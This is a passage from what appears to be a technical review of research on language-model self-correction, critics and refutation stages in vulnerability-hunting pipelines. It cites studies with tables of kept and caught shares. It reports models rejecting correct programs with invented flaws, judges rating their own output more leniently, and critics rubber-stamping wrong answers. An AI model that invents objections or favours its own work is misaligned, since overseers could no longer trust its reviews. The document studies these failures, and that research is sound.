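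By these standards, they found no study that showed prompted models correcting themselves on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For instance, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately, and one asked to make 24 from four given numbers can check its answer by doing the arithmetic.

### Finding an error and fixing it

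A model may fail to correct itself because it doesn't notice the error or because it can't fix it. For a refuter, only the first failure matters. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and fixing errors separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first mistaken step, if any, in each. The best model, GPT-4, correctly identified that step, or the absence of a mistake, in 52.9% of the solutions. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on four of the five kinds of puzzle.

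Correcting a mistake was easier than finding it. Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 which step was wrong, and it rewrote that step and continued from there. On puzzles about tracking swapped objects, this turned 44% of wrong answers into right ones. It also turned 7% of right answers into wrong ones, since a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. At those rates, a model with 50% accuracy would improve to 68.6%, but one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%.

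A refuter only has to judge the whole finding, not locate the exact step that is wrong. Tyen and colleagues also tested whether a reported mistake anywhere in a solution predicted a wrong final answer. About 85% of the solutions had wrong answers, so calling every solution wrong would have scored 78 on their measure, which averages performance on right and wrong answers, weighted by how common each is. GPT-4, checking one step at a time, scored between 76 and 86 depending on the puzzle, which is little better than rejecting every solution.

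More checking also produced more false alarms. The models were much better at recognising a flawless solution when they judged it as a whole than when they reasoned about each step. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each call to the model has some chance of reporting a mistake, so more calls make at least one report more likely. A refuter that examines every link in a long attack path, and rejects the finding if any link looks weak, risks rejecting a valid finding for the same reason.

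Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, ran a similar test on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, with three models that are now old. Each model saw only its own wrong solutions:

| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with the model's own hint about the location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
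| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected almost three times as many solutions as it recognised as wrong. It may have solved the problems again and got them right. A refuter benefits from solving a problem again only if it compares the new solution with the old one. The hints made two of the three models worse, probably because the models often pointed to the wrong step.

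Li tested only wrong solutions, so the detection rates measure the share of these caught but not the share of right solutions accepted. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5's 82% could therefore reflect skill at finding errors or just a tendency to call solutions wrong.

Li also proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to correct. DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate of the three models and corrected the smallest share of its errors. But it made only 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates.

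### What newer models can do

More recent experiments are less discouraging. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested models from Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google on six benchmarks. One was SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a whole formula holds. A solution can be very hard to find, but it can be checked by going through the formula part by part. Two others were harder question sets, BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) for reasoning and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) for expert knowledge. The other three were word games.

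On SAT, self-correction improved every model. Mistral Large's score rose from 35% to 65%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76% to 94%. Stav and colleagues report that self-correction removed an average of 66% of the errors and changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On BBEH and HLE, it did so in up to 13.25% of cases.

Those last two figures are shares of all questions, including the ones the model had got wrong to begin with. For a refuter, the relevant figure is the share of right answers spoiled. It follows from the same counts, and on hard questions it is much higher:

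| Model | SAT | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 35% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 38% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 8% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% | 23% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 0% | 3% | 27% |

The HLE percentages rest on small numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 22 of 200 questions correctly, then changed 17 of those answers to wrong ones. Some of the 17 were probably lucky guesses that the model had no good reason to keep. Its accuracy still rose slightly because it also corrected 22 of its 178 wrong answers.

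Gemini Pro, the strongest model, changed the smallest share of right answers to wrong ones on the two harder sets. It corrected 25% of its own errors on BBEH's multiple-choice questions, where the other models corrected 11% to 27%, but only 9% on BBEH's other questions, where the other models corrected 14% to 24%. These results neither confirm nor rule out Li's suggestion that stronger models have more trouble correcting their own errors.

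To find out which tasks suit self-correction, Stav and colleagues had two judge models rate the 23 kinds of task in BBEH for how easy their answers are to verify and how much reasoning they need. The gain from self-correction, averaged across five models, had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning (1 would mean identical rankings). Self-correction raised scores by 13.4 percentage points on puzzles about who is lying and lowered them by 4.3 points on movie recommendations, which rated low on both scales. The pattern was weaker for individual models, and the correlation with verifiability was statistically significant for three of the five.

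One failure occurred in Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue to guide a partner to certain words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a sign that the prompt needs adjusting. A high rate is only a hint, though, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and improved. Neither a revision rate nor a refuter's rejection rate measures whether the model objected to the right things.

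Stav and colleagues' results are good evidence that newer models can improve their own answers unaided on suitable tasks. However, the study did not compare self-correction with voting, so it is unclear whether another use of the extra calls would have worked better.

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also found gains on CorrectBench, a benchmark covering 11 correction methods, but results varied widely by method. On GSM8K, Self-Refine raised scores by an average of 5.3 points, while Reflexion, run without the external tools it normally uses, lowered them by 18.8. Models trained to reason at length before answering gained little, possibly because they already check their work as they reason.

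The most striking gain in CorrectBench was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A starting score below that suggests a problem with the first prompt or the benchmark's answer parsing, and the second pass may have recovered points that a better first prompt would not have lost.

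### Why a good starting score makes revision risky

The largest of these tests, Zhang's *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), covers 29 open-weight models but none of the leading commercial ones. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages; for 10 of 28 on GSM8K; and for 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim.

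Zhang explains much of this variation with a formula. If a model starts with accuracy *A*, repairs a share *R* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *H* of its right ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*)·*R* − *A*·*H*

Revision raises accuracy only when a model's initial accuracy, *A*, is below *R*/(*R* + *H*), where *R* is the share of wrong answers it corrects and *H* is the share of right answers it makes wrong. Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ both corrected 35% of their wrong answers, but the 8B model made 19% of its right answers wrong, compared with only 5% for the 70B model. The 8B model still gained 25.5 percentage points while the 70B model lost 1.1, because the 8B model started at 17% accuracy and the 70B model at 89%.

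The formula also helps to explain the 2023 results. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K. Even if it had corrected 35% of its errors, its accuracy would have fallen if it had also changed more than about 1.6% of its right answers to wrong ones. In CorrectBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a method in which the model writes questions to check its own answer. On the three hardest datasets, it corrected 41% of its errors and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. By the formula, those rates would raise the accuracy of a model that starts below 84% and lower the accuracy of one that starts above it.

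A mandatory stage reviews every answer, but a pipeline could instead select which answers to review. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide which answers to revise, based on signals such as the model's confidence in its first attempt. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision lost the whole gain because the classifier kept the first answers. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records do not confirm that every classifier was tested on questions outside its training data. The results suggest that selective review is worth testing, but also that a bad classifier can block more helpful revisions than harmful ones.

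### From revising answers to rejecting findings

When a model wrongly rejects a correct answer during revision, it replaces that answer with a wrong one, whereas a refutation stage only removes it. The same verdicts can therefore lower accuracy when a model uses them to revise answers and raise precision when it uses them to filter answers.

Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ is a convenient example, because changing a yes-or-no answer amounts to rejecting it. Suppose a pipeline had deleted every answer the model changed, instead of accepting the change:

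| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 2,921 | 349 | 89.3% |
| After revision | 2,884 | 386 | 88.2% |
| After deleting the changed answers | 2,762 | 227 | 92.4% |

As a refuter, the model would have kept 95% of the right answers and caught 35% of the wrong ones. Precision would have risen by three percentage points, but the model would have discarded 159 right answers to remove 122 wrong ones.

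The negative results on self-correction therefore do not prove that refutation stages lower precision. A refutation stage raises precision if it rejects a larger share of false candidates than of true ones, which is easier than revising answers so that more are corrected than spoiled. On questions with more than two possible answers, the share of errors repaired also understates the share caught, because a model that replaces one wrong answer with another has not repaired the error, even though a filter would have been right to reject the first answer.

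The figures for spoiled answers, meaning right answers changed to wrong ones, apply directly to refuters. In the first round on CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 lost so much accuracy that it must have spoiled at least about half of its right answers. A refuter with the same judgement would keep at most about half of the right answers it checked. On GSM8K, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 178, so it must have spoiled at least 13, more than the nine errors it had to find.

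A filter also loses findings that a reviser could have corrected. For example, a hunting agent might find a real flaw but name the wrong function or describe an attack that would not quite work. A refuter that tests the claim as written would be right to reject it, and the flaw would go unreported. A pipeline can reduce this loss by allowing a third verdict that sends the finding back for correction.

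In other respects, these experiments may underestimate a refuter. A model answering an exam question has to choose the single best answer, so it has already weighed the alternatives once. An agent told to list anything suspicious has not, so a second look has more errors to find. The refuter may also read files the first agent never opened, which gives it outside information.

The findings on verifiability suggest giving the refuter narrow questions. Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction works when a model can check the parts of its answer one at a time. A list of candidate findings already comes in separate parts, but each part must also be easy to check, such as whether a function exists or whether a particular line limits the length of an input. Self-correction has been much less reliable on questions of judgement, such as whether a flaw gives an attacker anything worth having.

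Requiring evidence before a rejection protects true findings, but it does not help a model find errors. In some of Zhang's GSM8K runs, the prompt told the model to keep its previous answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction, much as VulnHunter's prompt requires evidence by file and line. OLMo-3-7B had 533 of 1,319 answers right before the review, and it made none of those wrong and corrected none of the other 786. In another run that let the model keep or change each answer, Llama 3.1 8B chose to change 731. A similar rule can make one model far too lenient and another quick to object, so a team that replaces its refuter's model has to measure both shares again, even if it keeps the same prompt.

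## Experiments on critics that accept too much or reject too much

A model that judges another model's work can accept too much or reject too much. If it over-accepts, nearly everything passes, so its kept share is high and its caught share is low. If it over-rejects, it finds fault with sound work and its kept share falls. The same model can do both. OpenAI's GPT-4o was on a panel of judges that approved most of the wrong feedback on student programs, and in a different experiment it rejected 73% of the correct programs it was given.

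### Judges that approve almost everything

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled about 6,000 comments from six of the models and found 92% of them valid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

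A judge with a kept share of 96% and a caught share of 25% would discard about 220 of the 5,520 valid labelled comments and 113 of the 453 invalid ones, raising precision from 92% to 94%. About 91% of its verdicts would be right, compared with 92% for a judge that accepted every comment.

The task is hard because a comment can diagnose the fault correctly and still propose a fix that does not work, and because the judge has to compare what the student meant with what the code does. The strictest judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but kept only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge. At that rate, it would reject almost 900 valid comments in the labelled set.

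Jain and colleagues' remedy is a minority veto, which is milder than letting any single refuter reject a comment. All 14 judges label a comment as valid or invalid, and a program rejects it if at least four label it "invalid", even if the other ten approve. The program ignores missing labels, whereas a rule requiring a large majority of "valid" votes would in effect count each one as an objection. In their experiment, 9.7% of the labels were unusable, mostly because a judge had not followed the output format.

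The minority veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and kept 95.5% of the valid ones. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold, so another team would have to label some of its own data before using the rule.

Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid, whereas a refuter has to decide which comments to drop. The largest error in their estimate was 2.8 percentage points with the veto, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote on the same cleaned-up data. At the veto's rates, about 250 valid comments would be wrongly rejected and 313 invalid ones wrongly accepted. These errors nearly cancel in the total, so the estimate is close even though more than two thirds of the invalid comments got through. Correcting for each judge's estimated kept and caught shares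 reduced the largest error to 1.2 points, but this correction also applies only to the total and can't be used to identify which comments to drop.

Fourteen judges may have helped so little because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers that score a model's answers during training. In one of those studies, nine leading judge models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

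The survey also helps explain why some checkers accept too much and others reject too much. Language models used as judges usually err towards accepting. On competition mathematics, one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A reward model trained to score mathematics had the opposite problem, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of right ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the error depends on what a checker tests and who built it. Appearance also matters, since some judges usually approved responses that consisted only of a stock opening phrase or a single symbol.

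The survey describes a checker that worked without a reference answer and caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of the right answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter. A refuter with this pattern would be most likely to reject the valid findings that are hardest to follow, which in a search for vulnerabilities may well be the ones that nobody else has reported.

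### Critics that take over the proposer's framing

More recent models are better critics of their own work, though they still miss a lot. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model answered programming-contest problems or ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. The same model then acted as critic and agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model read the exchange and gave a verdict.

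The critics' verdicts are the closest equivalent here to a self-refutation stage. The shares below follow from the counts Elasky and colleagues report. The last column gives the precision a pipeline would have had before and after dropping every answer the critic disputed.

| Critic | Task | Kept share | Caught share | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 99% | 78% | 63% → 88% |
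| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 97% | 49% | 61% → 74% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programs | 95% | 73% | 74% → 91% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programs | 96% | 47% | 68% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 84% | 63% | 65% → 81% |

Precision rises by 11 to 26 points, and four of the five critics reject fewer than one in 20 right answers. These figures are encouraging for a refuter that runs no tests, although both tasks have answers that are either right or wrong. The critics still accept too much, endorsing between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers.

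To find out why, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and label how each critic had reasoned. In 85% to 100% of the endorsements Opus reviewed, the critic had adopted the proposer's framing. On a puzzle, for example, it would check that the answer followed from the proposer's rule, but not that the rule fit the example grids. When critics reached the right verdict, they had almost always worked out the problem themselves. No person checked Opus's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Opus also did not review the smallest model's critiques.

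A refuter can make the same mistake with a security finding. If the finding is that a function copies untrusted input without checking its length, the refuter may confirm that the length check is missing without verifying whether an attacker's input can reach the function.

The prompt may have made the critic more lenient. In the programming experiments, it told the critic to agree with any reasonable solution and warned that it would lose if it disputed a correct solution or missed a flaw. A refuter told to disprove each finding has quite different instructions, and the evidence from code review shows what can happen when instructions favor rejection.

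### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models a task description and a correct program and asked whether the program met the description. The first prompt required only a yes or no. The second also required an explanation, and the third added a corrected program if the answer was no. The programs came from HumanEval; MBPP, a set of short Python exercises; and QuixBugs, a small collection of classic algorithms with known bugs and their corrections.

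On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct programs when asked for a yes-or-no verdict, 22.0% when it also had to explain, and 11.0% when it had to explain and fix. The acceptance rate fell less for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 59.1% to 53.0%, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 78.0% to 67.0%. Every program was correct, so the experiment measured over-rejection but not whether the longer prompts also caught more bugs.

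The follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), had five models judge a correct and a buggy program for each of more than 700 tasks. The table compares the HumanEval results from a yes-or-no prompt with those from a prompt that asked for an explanation and a fix. Precision here is the share of accepted programs that were correct, and it reflects the test's equal numbers of correct and buggy programs.

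| Model | Kept share | Caught share | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% → 27% | 98% → 100% | 97% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% → 64% | 98% → 99% | 97% → 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74% → 66% | 91% → 95% | 90% → 92% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 64% → 51% | 93% → 95% | 91% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% → 16% | 83% → 94% | 71% → 72% |

With the longer prompt, GPT-4o caught the four buggy programs it had missed with the simple prompt, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones. The gain in precision is uncertain. GPT-4o accepted none of 164 buggy programs, but its true rate of accepting them could be as high as 1.8%, which would put precision at 94%, lower than with the simple prompt. On MBPP, the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451, while the number of buggy ones it accepted fell from 19 to almost none.

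The longer prompt made Llama 3.1 8B stricter but barely improved its precision. The model accepted 70 correct and 28 buggy programs with the simple prompt, and 26 correct and 10 buggy programs with the longer one. Randomly discarding programs accepted under the simple prompt would have worked about as well. A second run of the longer prompt did slightly better, accepting 29 correct and eight buggy programs. On the 40 QuixBugs tasks, the first run accepted nine correct and 12 buggy programs, which put precision below the base rate of 50%. The second run accepted 12 correct and seven buggy programs, which shows how much results on 40 tasks can vary between runs.

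Longer prompts can make a model more lenient. When Mistral Small had to explain its verdict but not fix the code, it rejected fewer correct HumanEval programs than before and accepted twice as many buggy ones.

The longest prompt asked for the verdict first, and for an explanation and a fix only if the verdict was no, so written reasoning did not lead the models to their wrong verdicts. Merely asking for a fault and a repair seems to have made "no" more likely. The experiments did not test a refuter that has to examine the code and write down its evidence before giving a verdict, which might behave differently.

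Jin and Chen tried two other prompts in 2025. In the first, the model listed everything the program had to do and checked each item. In the second, it summarised the required behaviour and the actual behaviour separately, then compared them. GPT-4o accepted 72.0% of the correct HumanEval programs with the checklist and 85.4% with the comparison. Both prompts are plausible improvements on simply telling the model to find faults, but this experiment included no buggy programs, so they may only have made the model more lenient. The baseline is also unstable. In the 2026 study, the same model accepted 74% of correct HumanEval programs with a plain yes-or-no prompt, 21 points more than in 2025.

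### Invented flaws and checks on the critic

A model that rejects a correct program and explains why has to describe a flaw that isn't there. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 such explanations by their main claim. In 48.2% of them, the claim was that the logic was wrong or a step was missing, often without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task description, 13.2% described an error at a boundary, such as a loop that stops one step early, and 11.7% were based on a misreading of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. A refuter that made these errors would produce objections that look like substantive findings about the code.

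Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work, including OpenAI's 2024 paper on CriticGPT, in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in code but could also describe problems that did not exist. In their own experiments, critics disputed 1% to 3% of the correct puzzle answers and 4% to 16% of the correct programs. They suggest that a false account of how a program runs can easily convince a reader who isn't running it, whereas a made-up puzzle rule quickly conflicts with the examples.

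In one of their cases, the critic objected to a correct program that passed all ten tests. It traced the program by hand, skipped a line that lowers a counter at the end of each loop, and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the skipped line, but the critic repeated the same trace.

Requiring evidence does not prevent this. In these experiments, the prompt allowed the judge to call a program incorrect only if it gave a concrete input on which the program failed and traced the wrong output. In another case, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge overruled them. It traced a failure in which the program supposedly overwrote the last item of a list, although the line just above the one it quoted prevents that. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the instruction to construct a counterexample encouraged the model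 to invent one. VulnHunter's file-and-line rule could fail in the same way.

A rejection can also be right for the wrong reason. When the models in Jin and Chen's 2026 study correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations nearly always described the symptom accurately, such as wrong output, but named the right kind of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. GPT-4o graded the explanations. Someone who audits rejected findings by checking the refuter's stated reason would therefore sometimes find the reason false and restore a finding that deserved rejection.

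A proposed fix gives the pipeline something firmer to check than an explanation. Jin and Chen built a filter that steps in whenever a model rejects a program and offers a corrected version. It runs both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. What happens next depends on the results:

- If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix changed nothing that mattered, and the filter overturns the rejection.
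- If the original passes and the fix fails, the model has broken a working program, and the filter again overturns the rejection.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the model found a real bug, and the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the extra tests may be at fault, so the filter goes back to the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

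Averaged over the five models, the filter cut the share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. The share of buggy programs accepted rose from 3.7% to 4.6% on HumanEval. Changing the threshold alone could hardly have recovered so many correct programs while accepting so few additional buggy ones. However, the filter had the benchmark's own tests, and a team with trustworthy tests for a program would not need a model to judge it. The gain would probably be smaller with only the tests that GPT-4o wrote.

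Another option is to have a model check the objection. The training of DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model from 2025, includes a second check on whether the flaws reported by the first check exist. The checking model has to test the objection itself, though. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, adding a critic improved the final judge's verdicts for three of the five pairs of models, and in those pairs the judge usually tested the critic's claims. When the judge gpt-oss-20B saw only the proposer's side, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts, but this fell to 16% to 31% when it also saw a critic's argument. In one of its failures, the critic had found an input that broke the program, and the judge dismissed it by citing a special case that the code does not contain.

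For the pairs that benefited, one critique was enough. Letting the proposer and critic answer each other changed few verdicts and did not improve accuracy, so a pipeline might better use those calls to check the objection independently.

### What a devil's-advocate prompt changes

Some devil's-advocate prompts, such as VulnHunter's, only tell the model to disprove a claim. Others give it a role such as sceptic or hostile reviewer, tell it to cite mainly evidence against the claim, or state that the claim is wrong. All of these prompts will probably make the model reject more claims, but they may not make it better at telling true claims from false ones.

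Models do not always keep the roles they are assigned. Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, studied a system that assesses political statements with three advocates, one critical, one balanced and one charitable, each of which sees a fact-check of the statement. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the critic for 30 statements, five times each, and scored the factual quality of each statement from −2 to +2. Another model then classified whether the critic's text took a critical stance. It did in all 22 runs with a score of −2, in 78% of the 72 runs with a score of −1, and in none of the 56 runs with a score of zero or higher. The charitable role showed the opposite pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never kept it in the 75 runs in which it scored the facts at −1.

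Taken at face value, this means that a model told to attack a claim does not attack everything, which would protect true findings. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest because the critic supplied the factual scores itself, and a critic that had decided to defend a statement would naturally score its facts highly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had also written the fact-checks. Dietrich did not test a refuter on code, where there is usually no fact-check to consult. The code-review experiments show that models can find many objections to correct work when they have only their own reading to rely on.

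In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) made models more sceptical without prompting them to be. They added a fixed pattern of numbers, derived from a model playing a role, to the internal activations of two open models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. The patterns for the Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate roles all made the models agree less with opinions that users had stated on philosophical questions. On Gemma, the Skeptic pattern lowered agreement by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than a pattern built specifically to reduce such agreement.

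To test whether the models had merely become contrary, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. With the Skeptic or Judge pattern, it still gave the correct fact in all 16 cases. With Devil's Advocate, the AI grader could not decide whether three of the answers were correct. The unmodified model had also scored 16 out of 16, so the test could not show any improvement in telling true claims from false ones, and claims such as "water is a chemical element" are much easier to judge than a disputed vulnerability. Random patterns of the same strength also reduced Qwen's agreement, so part of the effect may come from any disturbance to the model. The experiment shows that a model can be more sceptical of opinions and still get easy facts right, but it is little help to a pipeline's designer in predicting how a prompt will work on hard ones.

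*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tests the wording of critical prompts most directly. It separates telling a model that its answer was wrong from critiquing its reasoning, which such prompts often combine. The questions described situations in which a correlation can lead the reader to a wrong conclusion about cause and effect. The test used 170 questions that GPT-4 Turbo had answered incorrectly, plus 49 that it had answered correctly, to see how often it would switch to a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote the critiques from the question and the reasoning, without seeing the correct answer.

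| What GPT-4 Turbo was told | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 94% | 54% |
| That it was wrong, with no critique | 69% | 82% |
| A critique of its causal reasoning | 100% | 56% |
| A general critique of similar length | 100% | 35% |
| A critique of its causal reasoning, and that it was wrong | 90% | 85% |

Adding "you were wrong" to the causal critique led the model to correct more wrong answers but keep fewer right ones, as a stricter threshold would. Adding the critique to "you were wrong" improved both rates, from 69% to 90% and from 82% to 85%. The critique's content therefore seems to have helped the model tell right answers from wrong ones, while the accusation alone mostly made it more likely to change its answer.

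The samples are small. A loss of 31% of the right answers is 15 flips out of 49, and zero flips out of 49 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Chang and Geng repeated the causal critique in a separate run and again saw no flips in 49. They also point out that the benchmark favours their method, because its designers made the tempting causal conclusion wrong, so encouraging causal caution tends to lead to the right answer.

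GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern, giving up 30% of its right answers when told only that it was wrong and none after a critique that didn't say so. GPT-4 Turbo's results deserve more weight, though, because something went wrong with GPT-5.2. It answered about 1,350 of the benchmark's 1,360 questions incorrectly in this run, compared with 50 wrong answers two months earlier under the same prompt. That would have left only about ten right answers to test, but about 49 were reported.

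This suggests that a refuter's prompt should ask for specific weaknesses in the argument without claiming that the finding is false. VulnHunter's line that half of all candidates were false is a mild form of that claim, and it doesn't help the refuter decide whether a particular candidate is false.

The tone of a critique also affects the threshold. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tested five models on causal questions, then gave them either a polite or an authoritative critique. Compared with the polite critique, the authoritative one made Llama 3.3 70B abandon 14.1 percentage points more of its right answers and correct 11.2 points more of its wrong ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the increases were 8.2 and 9.2 points. GPT-3.5 abandoned 14.8 points more of its right answers and corrected no more of its wrong ones, and GPT-4o hardly reacted.

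Firmness did help when the experimenters added a confident but wrong hint to arithmetic problems. Claude answered 98.0% correctly after an authoritative critique and 94.4% after a polite one. In one example, the polite critic suggested that the hint might point to a forgotten setup fee, and Claude added a fee that the problem never mentioned. The authoritative critic ignored the hints and pointed out where the conclusion didn't match the working, so the advantage may come as much from the critique's content as from its tone.

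### When the benefit depends on the grader

Almost every figure on critics depends on how someone decided which answers were right. Tests or an answer key can settle this for programs and puzzles, but researchers often have another model judge arguments about cause and effect. Chang and Geng show how much that choice can affect the results.

Two models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, graded the same responses from before and after a critique. The net effect of a critique is the number of wrong answers it corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this was +30 under GPT-4o's grading and −11 under GPT-5.2's. Claude abandoned 17.1% of its right answers according to GPT-4o and 33.3% according to GPT-5.2, so its kept share as a judge of its own answers was either 83% or 67%, depending on the grader.

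Chang and Geng sort models into four types by how they respond to criticism. Three of the five models changed type when the grader changed, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o did not. Chang and Geng take the stronger grader to be the more accurate one, which is plausible, but a disagreement between two models cannot by itself show which is right. The more flattering result is also suspect because its grader, GPT-4o, was the default author of the critiques, and a model may well approve of changes made in response to its own critiques.

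A team has the same problem if it uses one model to refute findings and then uses that model, or a closely related one, to judge how many of the rejected findings were true. Where two graders disagree, the team could check a sample of the cases by human review or by running code. This would show which grader is more reliable, and whether either is accurate enough to measure the share of true findings that survive refutation.

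## Whether the refuter should be a fresh session or a different model

A refuter that shares the hunting agent's misconceptions will approve the findings that rest on them. Designers can make the two err differently by running the refuter in a new session, showing it the claim without the argument for it, or using a model from another family. For example, the industrial-security company Dragos gives its refuters only the claim, and Cloudflare's pipeline uses two models. Designers can use these methods separately or together, and the evidence for each is different.

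### A new session

Models seem to judge work more leniently when they recognise it as their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that they rate their earlier output more favourably than identical output attributed to another model. A fresh session removes the conversation that marks the work as the model's own.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether this helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and then planted five errors in each. One error, for example, made a function count Saturdays as business days. The same model reviewed every item under four conditions, three times each, for a total of 360 reviews. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and all figures are percentages:

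| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | The whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| New session with the request | The original request and the item | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| New session, item only | The item | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |

Precision is probably too low throughout, because a real error that nobody planted counts as a false finding.

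The paper's first version reported that the item-only review beat all three alternatives. In the revised version, Song excluded one run of same-session reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song also averaged the remaining runs instead of testing only the first. The item-only review had scored 37.2 in that first run, but 25.0 and 23.7 in later runs. After these changes, only the item-only review's advantage over the second same-session review remained statistically significant.

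Even that comparison is confounded. The prompt for the second review told the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, which would steer it away from errors it had already found. The new-session reviews were also often in English, while the program that matched findings to planted errors compared them with Korean text. A reviewer in a new session reads only about 5,000 tokens instead of 50,000 or more, but this experiment doesn't establish that a new session works better than a single review in the old session.

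### Why extra rounds made reviews worse

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, used the same 30 items to test whether a second round helps when every round has its own session. In two of the designs, the first reviewer wrote questions about the item, and the second reviewer saw either the questions alone or the questions with answers from a separate session playing the author. In the third design, the second reviewer started again with only the item. Each two-round design reported the findings of both rounds. The table gives averages per item:

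| Design | Planted errors found, of 5 | False findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 30% |
| Second reviewer saw questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 20% |
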